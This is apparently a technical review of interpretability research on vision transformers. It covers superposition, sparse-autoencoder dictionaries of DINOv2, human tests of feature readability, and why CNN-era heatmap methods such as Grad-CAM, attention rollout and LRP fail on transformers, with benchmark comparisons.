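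| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single colour comes through perfectly, but two equal colours each come through at half strength. A weak colour mixed with a strong one disappears. Three equal colours cancel out, so white gives the same vector as black. Someone who knew the three directions, and knew that at most two colours were present, could work out the exact mixture from the two units, but in a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance.

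With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Among n features in d dimensions, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For three features in two dimensions, this gives 1/2, so no arrangement is better than the one at 120 degrees. For 32,000 features in 768 dimensions, it gives about 0.036. A single overlap this small is negligible, but twenty of them can add up to 0.7, nearly as much as a feature that is present. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with well-spread directions, a network can tell which features are present in every combination if the number present at once stays below a limit that grows like √d. For almost all combinations, the limit is higher, on the order of d/log n. They assume that features are either on or off, whereas features in a real network vary in strength.

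Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained very small networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features often occurred together, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

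The individual numbers in a ViT's 768-number embedding are a poor place to look for meaning, because you could rotate all the embedding vectors, adjust the weights to match, and get essentially the same model with different numbers. Inside the MLP layers, a function acts on each number separately, so single units there are more likely to represent something meaningful, although superposition can still spread a feature over many units.

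### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the features are directions, researchers need a method to find them. The most popular one for large models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that they train on the vectors of the model they want to explain:

1. They run many images through the frozen encoder and store the vector a of every token.
2. A single layer turns each vector into a much longer list of numbers, z = σ(aW + b), none of them negative.
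3. In the common TopK version, the function σ keeps the K largest entries and sets all others to zero.
4. The autoencoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the rows of a dictionary D, so that â = zD.
5. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the squared error ‖a − â‖² as small as possible.
6. For each entry of z, researchers look at the images and patches that give it its highest values, and name the concept if they can.

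Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few entries, regardless of whether people can understand those entries. Researchers only find out in the last step whether the entries are understandable.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, applied the method to a version of Meta's DINOv2 encoder that represents each image as 261 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. There are 256 patch tokens, one class token and four "registers", extra tokens that belong to no patch. Their dictionary has 32,000 concepts, of which about eight are active per token, so the roughly 200,000 numbers that represent an image become about 2,100 active entries. The rebuilt vectors account for just over 88 per cent of the variance in the originals. The concepts do not describe the remaining variance, just under 12 per cent, which the model may use.

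### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same kind of autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the concepts in one run's dictionary with those in another's to maximize overall similarity, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. Identical dictionaries would score 1. For DINOv2 and dictionaries of 2,000 concepts, the TopK autoencoder scored 0.54. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of 0.58 to its closest match in the next.

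As a first approximation, they take such a score to mean that half of the concepts survive a change of seed and the rest are new. The average would also be about 0.5 if every concept had a partner at an angle of about 60 degrees. In either case, a report that "the model uses concept 417" may describe the autoencoder's training run as much as the model.

One remedy is to require every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of vectors that the model produces. In practice, the method groups the vectors into 32,000 clusters, builds the entries from the cluster centres, and allows small deviations. This "relaxed archetypal" version scored 0.93 for stability and rebuilt the vectors about as well as the TopK version (89.3 against 89.5 per cent of the variance). Two older methods of matrix factorisation were just as stable but rebuilt only 55 and 67 per cent.

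A stable dictionary can still be wrong. In the published pseudocode, the dictionary starts as a list of cluster centres, so runs that share those centres may agree partly because they start from the same point. Fel and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In one, they checked whether the dictionary contains the directions that a classifier's last layer uses for its classes. For a supervised ViT and 32,000 concepts, the best matches had an average similarity of 0.29 with TopK and 0.50 with the relaxed version. A dictionary can score low without being wrong, because a class direction for "rabbit" may be a sum of separate concepts for ears, fur and paws.

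The other test used collages of four objects each, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, and checked whether a single entry could indicate whether each object was present. On DINOv2, TopK was right 81 per cent of the time and the relaxed version 94 per cent. But an entry that never signalled anything would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the set, because each object is missing from most collages. The standard TopK autoencoder therefore did much worse than 81 per cent suggests, even with artificial images whose contents were known.

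### What a dictionary of DINOv2 contains

The dictionary of 32,000 concepts uses the archetypal constraint, so its entries should be fairly reproducible. To see which concepts matter for a task, the researchers trained linear probes on DINOv2. A linear probe's output can be written as a sum of contributions from each concept, plus a remainder from the part of DINOv2's features that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The 50 most important concepts for outlining objects all respond to contours. The important concepts for estimating distance fall into three main groups, which respond to perspective lines, shadows, and changes between fine and coarse texture.

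For many ImageNet classes, the concepts most important for classification include one that is active everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts and describe their meaning roughly as "the object exists, but this token is not the object". Such a concept disappears when the researchers mask the object, so it is not a background detector. But a map of where it is active for "fox" would show grass and trees, and a user would probably conclude that the model recognises foxes by their surroundings. Elsewhere concepts are possible because self-attention passes information between patches.

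Hundreds of other concepts are active only on the registers and describe the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Three concepts show whether a token is on the left, right or bottom of the picture, and they are active across the entire dataset, which does not fit the assumption that every feature is rare. The directions are also less spread out than superposition would suggest, since some form tight clusters and others come in opposite pairs such as "white shirt" and "black shirt".

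Fel and colleagues therefore propose an alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. Each attention head produces a weighted average and the block adds these up, so a token might be a sum of several mixtures. For example, one mixture might be close to "rabbit" among animals, another to "brown" among colours and a third to "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around a typical example instead of a direction of unlimited length. They present this as a hypothesis with some supporting measurements. If it is correct, the standard autoencoder is designed to find the wrong kind of object, and better training alone would not fix that.

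### Whether larger models have more readable units

Superposition suggests that larger models might be easier to read, because a network with more units could give more features a unit of their own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the first large test of this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN with 89 million. They also compared networks trained on about a million ImageNet images with CLIP networks of the same design trained on 400 million images paired with text.

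The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated it and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images also strongly activated it. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Neither more parameters nor more training data improved their accuracy, and they scored slightly lower on the two newest designs, ViT and ConvNeXt, than on GoogLeNet. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The researchers had tested enough units to detect differences of ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller effect of size. Artificial images optimised to activate a unit helped participants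 less than real photographs did.

The 80 per cent accuracy also depended on an easy test, in which the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two models, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme images. They first took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than about 99 per cent of ImageNet images do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with the optimised images it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the first version were not always easy in this one. Participants had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but this did little to help them predict its response to more ordinary ones.

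Readability differed between layers in ways that the model averages did not show. In the two CLIP models, later layers were clearly more readable than early ones. This trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to read and early layers harder.

The experiment tested single units. If larger models store readable features as directions across many units, this test could not detect them.

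### Guessing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the 2023 test. A participant who sees corn in the least activating images can rule out a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit detects. To measure this, they replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for a CNN called ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for a ViT (1,840 trials).

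The original scores were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the ViT. After subtracting the baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own and the ViT 26 or 27 points, so the ranking reverses. If the scores are instead corrected by dividing each model's gain by the points available above its baseline, the two models are equal, because ResNet-50 gained 57 per cent of its 40 points and the ViT 57 per cent of its 46. The control experiment shows that a difference of three points in the 2023 scores cannot be interpreted without the baselines, which are known for only two of the nine models.

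### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests with no images to eliminate, and applied them to features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. They compared six vision transformers. Two were supervised, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models about the size of ViT-B.

For each model, the researchers trained a TopK autoencoder on the patch tokens from the last layer, using ImageNet images. They then chose 559 images from different ImageNet categories and, for each image, the three features that contributed most to the model's classification, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For every feature, participants saw an artificial image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph.

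In the pointing task, which measures "localizability", participants clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph. The score depends on p, the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the one at the click, and on p_μ, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

s = 0.5 × p/p_μ if p < p_μ, and otherwise s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ).

If the average value lies at 0.70 and the click at 0.91, the score is 0.85. A click on an average pixel scores 0.5, which the researchers call chance. But random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5 × p_μ, where p_μ is the position of the average value. This gives 0.40 in the example, so chance is somewhat lower than 0.5 for heatmaps with a small bright area.

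In the describing task, participants briefly described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. "Plausibility" is the similarity between the description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP, where chance level is 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the checks.

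| Median score | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last for localizability and agreement and second to last for plausibility. The Elsewhere concepts, which are among the most important features for several ImageNet classes, might be part of the reason. Someone who sees nine photographs of foxes may confidently write "fox" when the feature stands for something more complicated. A developer who judges features by how clear they seem could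 easily pick the wrong model.

The result is more solid for some models than for others. The pointing scores treat heatmaps from RISE, which masks random parts of the image, as the correct answer. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind. The plausibility scores held up better. ViT-B beat the four foundation models whichever of six other models replaced CLIP as the judge.

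The autoencoders were also unstable here. When they were retrained with a new random seed, between 50 per cent (CLIP) and 84 per cent (DINOv2) of the features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5. Leaving out the unstable features changed the localizability scores by at most 3.3 points and both supervised models stayed ahead, so instability does not seem to explain the gap.

### Features that cover a small area

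The best predictor of a model's scores was locality, meaning how far a feature's heatmap concentrates on a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with the Hoyer index,

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where x is the heatmap, n is its number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values without their signs, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 for a constant map and 1 for a single bright pixel. A map of four patches with the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 has H = 0.53. Across the six models, the correlation of locality was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

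This makes intuitive sense because a feature that is active on a dog's ear is easy to point at and name, whereas one that covers half the picture could be about almost anything in it. DINOv3 also fits the pattern. Its training uses Gram anchoring to keep patch tokens distinct, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 for localizability, but the models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

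Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship in 2023 and found that units with a clear peak of activity were not reliably easier to read than units with spread-out activity. Their study compared individual units, whereas the 2026 correlations compare the averages of six models and could reflect something else that the more local models share. The tasks also differ, because people can choose between whole images without knowing where the feature is. Training the same model with and without a term for locality would give stronger evidence than further correlations.

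More interpretable models also tended to agree more with people about similarities between broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset, but 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant on a second. Interpretability was not linked to agreement with people about fine visual detail.

### Size, training and capability

The ViT-B in the 2026 study and the four foundation models have nearly the same architecture and size but were trained differently. Their scores therefore suggest that some aspect of foundation-style training makes features harder to read in models of the same size. It could be the breadth of the data, the lack of fixed class labels or the training objective, but the study's results cannot show which.

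The choice of images may also have favoured the supervised models. The autoencoders were trained on ImageNet images, and the researchers selected features for their importance in telling ImageNet classes apart. If the supervised ViTs were trained on ImageNet's labels, as is common, training pushed their last layer to represent the same classes, most of which have everyday names. CLIP and DINOv3 also represent street signs, drawings, satellite images and much else, but the test excluded features useful mainly for those. Repeating the test with medical scans or road scenes, and with features that matter there, would show whether the gap persists.

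Together, the two studies provide no good evidence that individual features are harder to read in larger models, and almost no evidence about models with billions of parameters. The largest network in either study has 89 million parameters, about one seventy-fifth of DINOv3's 6.7 billion. In the 2026 study's only comparison of size, the larger ViT-B did better than ViT-S on localizability (86 against 80.3) and agreement, and equally well on plausibility. ViT-B's dictionary was also twice as large, so model size may not account for all of the difference. A larger model does have more features to go through, even if each one is no harder to read.

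Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is independent of capability, because their scores did not correlate significantly with any of three vision benchmarks. But with only six models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance at outlining objects was −0.77 (p = 0.072), and a standard approximate confidence interval for it runs from −0.97 to 0.11. All six correlations for classification and outlining were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a strong trade-off in which more capable models are harder to read. Only the third benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell which patches belong to the same object, gave correlations near zero.

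### Measuring without people

Tests with people are too expensive to cover whole models. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost around $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 concepts would cost about $114,000, and each new seed or layer would require another test.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried to replace the participants with a program. It uses a standard metric of perceptual similarity to compare each of the two new images with the nine strongly activating ones, and picks the closer match. For early layers of ResNet-50, it predicted people's choices moderately well, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse for later layers, which matter most for explaining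 a model's answer. Features in those layers are more abstract, and two images can share a feature without looking alike.

Klindt and colleagues also used similarity between images to compare single units with directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Directions they found by clustering scored higher than single units, as superposition predicts. The evidence is indirect, since a method that groups similar activations may do well on a measure of similarity whether or not people understand the result.

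According to Colin and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel produced automatic scores that correlate with the human results. Differences between models came mainly from a minority of extremely unreadable units, which they linked to superposition. If so, a model's average score is a poor guide to the risk that the one feature behind a particular decision is unreadable.

### From single features to a whole computation

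Even a perfect dictionary for the last layer would show only which concepts the answer "fox" depends on, not how the network computed those concepts from the pixels. To explain that, researchers would need a dictionary for every block and a way to establish which features in one block cause which features in the next. They call such a chain of connected features a circuit.

In the DINOv2 encoder, the last layer has about 2,100 active dictionary entries per photograph. If every layer has that many, there are up to 4.4 million possible links between two neighbouring layers. Most are presumably negligible, but researchers have to find out which. They also have to account for the part of each vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild, which remains unexplained and whose effects can grow or shrink from block to block.

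Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can calculate with features while they are in superposition, for example by computing absolute values. The steps of a calculation may therefore share units, just as features do. If so, switching off one unit to test its role would disturb several calculations at once.

The studies of DINOv2, CLIP and the other encoders described here mostly examine only the last layer. The work with linear probes traces one step, from concepts to answer, which is easy to trace because it is linear. For an Elsewhere concept to be active on a patch of grass, earlier blocks must have moved information about the fox to that patch from other patches. A map of where the concept is active does not show which attention heads did this.

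## Why heatmap methods built for older networks fail on transformers

Most well-known heatmap methods date from the era of CNNs. In a CNN, a value's position in a layer is a good guide to the part of the image it describes. Position is a weaker guide in a transformer, because attention mixes information from different patches. The methods fall into five families, each relying on an assumption that may not hold in transformers. Researchers working with foundation models often choose other kinds of explanation. Of the 96 explanation methods in the survey by Kazmierczak and colleagues, 76 are explainable by design and 20 are post hoc.

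### Gradients

For the class score F, the plain gradient map, also called a saliency map, is

M(x) = |∂F/∂x|.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a blank image, to the real image x:

M(x) = (x − x′) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα, for α from 0 to 1.

These methods work best if the gradient changes smoothly between similar images. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) explains why it often does not in a ViT. An attention layer multiplies its input X by weights that depend on X, so *DAVE* writes the layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B. By the product rule, its derivative has two parts. The first, L(X), is what the layer does to this particular image. The second, which can be much larger, describes how L would change if the image changed.

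For example, a layer might multiply its input, a single number x, by the weight L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). The weight stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so the output is always within 1% of the input. But near x = 1 the derivative of the output is about 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which can swing from 11 to −9 when x changes by only 0.003.

DAVE drops the second part and averages the first over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. The averaging also removes a grid pattern that the patch boundaries leave in the map. In a pointing test on a ViT, DAVE scored 60 per cent, compared with 33 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 58 for the best existing method. On DINO, a self-supervised encoder, it scored 51 per cent, against 50 for the best existing method. The part that DAVE drops includes the image's influence on the attention weights, so the map shows what attention passed on but not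 why the model attended to those patches.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late layer. If A^k is the grid of values for channel k, and Z is the number of positions in the grid, the heatmap is

M = ReLU(Σ α_k A^k), with α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂F/∂A^k_ij.

The first sum runs over channels and the second over positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. ResNet-50 averages each channel over the grid and then computes a weighted sum, so the α_k are proportional to the weights the classifier uses.

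A ViT usually computes the class score from the class token. The patch tokens that leave the last block then have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Users have to use the vectors that enter the last block instead. Implementation details like this can affect the results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, a plain ViT with 86 million weights, and measured a maximum sensitivity of 1.94 with a standard software library and 0.27 with the paper's own minimal version.

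Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight, which is a ratio of higher derivatives:

α = D₂ / (2D₂ + S·D₃).

D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the score at that position, and S is the sum of the channel's values. When every patch influences the score through the same attention step, the two terms in the denominator can almost cancel. With D₂ = 1, the weight is 100 if S·D₃ = −1.99 but −100 if S·D₃ = −2.01.

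Nishankar and colleagues measured the sensitivity of Grad-CAM++ on 100 images. On ViT-B/16, the median was 2.0, but the mean was 18.1 and the worst image reached 523. On Swin, a transformer in which patches exchange information only within small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

Swin and several other newer designs also shrink the grid as the image moves through the network. Their last layer has only 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each value covers a square 32 pixels wide. The blocks visible in such heatmaps come from enlarging this grid, not from the object.

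### Attention rollout

Attention rollout uses only the attention weights. If A_L is the attention matrix of block L, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, then

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}, starting with R₀ = I.

The class token's row in the final matrix is the heatmap. The identity matrix represents the part of each vector that a block leaves unchanged, and the factor ½ is accurate only if this part always counts for half. The formula also leaves out the values that attention passes on, the MLP layers and the class the user asks about, so an image with an elephant and a zebra gets the same map for both animals.

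Suppose a ViT spreads its attention evenly over all 197 tokens in the first 11 blocks, and in the twelfth the class token attends to only one patch. Rollout gives that patch a score of 0.0053 and every other patch 0.0051. If the first 11 blocks changed the vectors only a little, that patch's token still mainly represented its own patch, and the map should have highlighted it.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, also report that rollout often makes all tokens look about equally important. They used a deletion test that compares two opposite orders of removal, where a higher score is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and their own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38. On photographs with two classes of object, the scores were 0.15 and 0.46. The larger gap is to be expected, since rollout cannot distinguish evidence for one class from evidence for the other. BiCAM uses gradients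 for the chosen class and keeps negative scores, so a zebra in the photograph can count as evidence against "elephant".

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and passes it back through the network. Each layer should preserve the total, which researchers call conservation:

Σ R_j = Σ R_i = F,

where j runs over a layer's inputs and i over its outputs. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution. For the output y = 2a + b with a = 3 and b = 4, the contributions are 6 and 4. If the output has a relevance of 10, a receives 6 and b receives 4.

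The method needs such a rule for every operation in the network. Attention is difficult because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, and there is no obvious way to divide the relevance between them. Normalisation can make the relevance cancel out. Consider y = a/(a + b) with a = 3 and b = 1, so that y = 0.75. Doubling both inputs leaves y unchanged, so the products of gradient and input, 3/16 for a and −3/16 for b, add up to zero instead of 0.75. If the denominator is instead treated as a constant, 4, then a receives 0.75 and b receives 0, which add up to y.

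AttnLRP provides rules for the operations in a plain ViT, but not for the windows, shrinking grids and other additions in newer designs. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues applied it to five of these newer networks. The relevance that reached the input added up to zero in four of them, and to 3.08 times the class score in the fifth, Swin. The maps still scored between 0.80 and 0.98 in a pointing test, because a map that adds up to zero still has a brightest pixel, so a user could easily mistake these maps for valid explanations.

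### Masking

Masking methods need only the model's output, so they run on any architecture. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting class score:

M(x) = (1 / (N·E[M])) × Σ F(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i.

Here M_i is a mask with ones for visible pixels and zeros for hidden ones, N is the number of masks, E[M] is their average value, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Occlusion slides a grey square across the image instead, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for copies of the image with some segments hidden.

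These methods assume that the output falls when evidence is missing. Transformers that cope well with missing regions weaken this signal, as they also do in tests of faithfulness. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some regions also matter only in combination. A greedy search partly handles this difficulty by testing every remaining region at each step. With 64 regions, it needs 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model.

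Their method, TRACE, searches directly for a small set of regions. It samples many sets of a fixed size, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be picked in the next round. The researchers tested it on wrong answers that two multimodal models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, had given about the content of images. Applying a single mask corrected 94 and 96 per cent of these errors, which shows that the chosen regions can change the answer. But TRACE searches for masks with a strong effect, so it may also find some that work because the masked image is unlike the images the model was trained on.

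### Background patches that store global information

Attention maps of large ViTs often contain bright specks over sky or plain walls. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) traces them to a few patch tokens whose vectors are much longer than the rest. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises evidence from a 40-block DINOv2 encoder, where these vectors have lengths above 150 and occur mostly where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. These tokens are worse than others for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch but better for classifying the whole image. The network apparently stores information about the entire picture in patches with little content of their own.

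If the class token attends to such a patch in the sky above a dog, the heatmap shows a bright speck there. The speck correctly marks the token that received attention, but it is misleading about which pixels mattered, because the information stored in that token may have come from the dog.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* proposes training the network again with added registers, which are tokens without a patch. The paper compares DINOv2, DeiT-III (a supervised ViT) and an open version of CLIP, each with and without registers. In all three, the specks coincide with the long vectors, and the maps have far fewer specks when registers are added.

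*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) offers a fix without retraining. A small set of neurons causes the long vectors, and activating these neurons at other positions moves the vectors there. Moving them to an extra token at test time makes the maps cleaner. This intervention is stronger evidence that the long vectors cause the specks than the fact that the two appear in the same places.

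Later papers identify and use these tokens in different ways. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2 per cent of each model's vectors as outliers, about four per image for a grid of 196 patches. Every model has a longest 2 per cent, so the cutoff alone cannot show whether a model has the problem, and the paper also tests how well these tokens predict their position, their pixels and the image's class. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model for sequences of images, registers carry information from one image to another, so the relevant evidence may not be in the image the user is looking at.

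Long vectors do not always hold useful information. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that, in image generators, classifiers using the longest registers classified the image with only about 2 per cent accuracy, while those using some registers of moderate length reached about 90 per cent.

Adding register tokens makes heatmaps cleaner but not more complete. The registers hold information that has no position in the image, so a heatmap of the patch tokens leaves it out. In DINOv2, this information includes concepts for lighting, blur and style.

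### Inverted maps from CLIP

CLIP users can make a simple heatmap without gradients by comparing the embedding of each patch with the embedding of a text such as "a dog" and rescaling the similarities to run from 0 to 1. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) reports that these maps often highlight the background instead of the object. The same happened with Grad-CAM and with a method made for models of images and text.

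The rescaling can make the effect look stronger than it is, because the map shows full contrast even if the similarities only range from 0.20 to 0.22.

An earlier paper, *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), attributes the inversion to the pooling step, which combines the patches into one embedding. CLIP's training compares only this combined embedding with the text, so nothing forces a single patch's embedding to match the words for what is in it. The inversion also appears in CLIP models with a ResNet encoder, so it cannot be due to the ViT alone. However, CLIP's ResNets also use attention for pooling, so attention could still be the cause.

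The paper proposes a different pooling step and, more simply, reversing the map. Reversed maps agree better with what people expect, but they aren't necessarily more faithful to the model. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere except on the object, show that background tokens can carry real evidence about an object. If CLIP has similar features, its original maps could be partly correct in highlighting the background.

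### Scores for localisation

Researchers often judge heatmaps by whether they highlight the object. The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object, and the score is the share of images with a hit. The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map and the object's exact outline:

E = (sum of scores on the object) / (sum of all scores).

Suppose four patches have scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the object covers the first and third. The map counts as a hit, and E = 0.7.

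The boxes in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues cover 59 per cent of the image on average, and randomly placed points scored 0.61 in the pointing game. The exact outlines cover 18 per cent, so a random map has an energy score of about 0.18. Neither the pointing game nor the energy score measures faithfulness.

### A controlled comparison

This benchmark, from August 2026, applies 13 methods to eight trained classifiers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images for each. The networks are ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer designs: Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which needs less computation because it avoids comparing every pair of tokens. The table shows nine of the methods on three of the networks. Its last column gives the maximum sensitivity on ViT-B/16.

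| Method | Pointing: ResNet-50 | Pointing: ViT-B/16 | Pointing: EfficientViT-B2 | Energy: ResNet-50 | Energy: ViT-B/16 | Energy: EfficientViT-B2 | Sensitivity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 2.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 16.41 |
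| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 17.18 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | – | – | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | – | – | 0.93 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | – | – | – | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | – | – | – | 1.68 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | – |

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing score on each network. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correlation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. A developer who picks the best method on a CNN therefore has little assurance that it will also be the best on a transformer.

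A method can get a high pointing score and still produce a poor map. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score of 1.00 on Swin-B, but only 51 per cent of its energy was on the object. None of the six gradient and Grad-CAM methods with energy scores put more than 60 per cent on the object for any network. Wróbel and colleagues report around 80 per cent for several methods, but they count everything inside a box around the object, so their figures are not comparable with these.

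Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its pointing score of 0.64 was barely better than random. A constant heatmap would also be stable but uninformative. Rollout is undefined on the other seven networks because they have no class token that attends to all patches.

The results for a plain ViT are better than the general conclusion suggests. Grad-CAM's energy score was nearly the same on ViT-B/16 (0.56) as on ResNet-50 (0.58), though the plain gradient's score fell more, from 0.44 on ResNet-50 to 0.30 on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM collapsed on the two EfficientViT networks, but most large encoders, including those of CLIP and DINOv3, are plain ViTs. With just eight networks, the statistical tests could confirm only the largest differences between methods, such as SmoothGrad's advantage over the plain gradient.

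### HiLRP and the four types of operation

*HiLRP*, from September 2026, extends relevance propagation to the newer transformers. Nishankar and colleagues observe that these networks mostly arrange the same few operations in different ways. They sort the operations into four types and give each a rule that preserves the total relevance:

- Linear maps: each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution.
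- Products of two quantities that both depend on the image: the method treats one factor, such as the attention weights, as fixed and sends all the relevance through the other.
- Normalisation and gates: the method treats the denominator or the gate as a fixed number.
- Reindexing, such as cutting the grid into windows: the relevance moves with the numbers.

If every step preserves the total, so does any sequence of steps. A new architecture built from these operations needs no new rule.

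On the five networks where AttnLRP had lost or inflated the relevance, HiLRP had pointing scores between 0.96 and 0.98. It was less successful at conservation. The relevance of the pixels added up to 77 per cent of the class score for Swin-B, 38 for PVT-v2, 35 and 13 for the two EfficientViT networks, and 16 for MaxViT. The researchers attribute the gap to a rule that favours positive weights in the first layers to reduce noise. Conservation is exact for the operations their proof covers, but a heatmap that accounts for 13 per cent of the class score does not fully decompose it.

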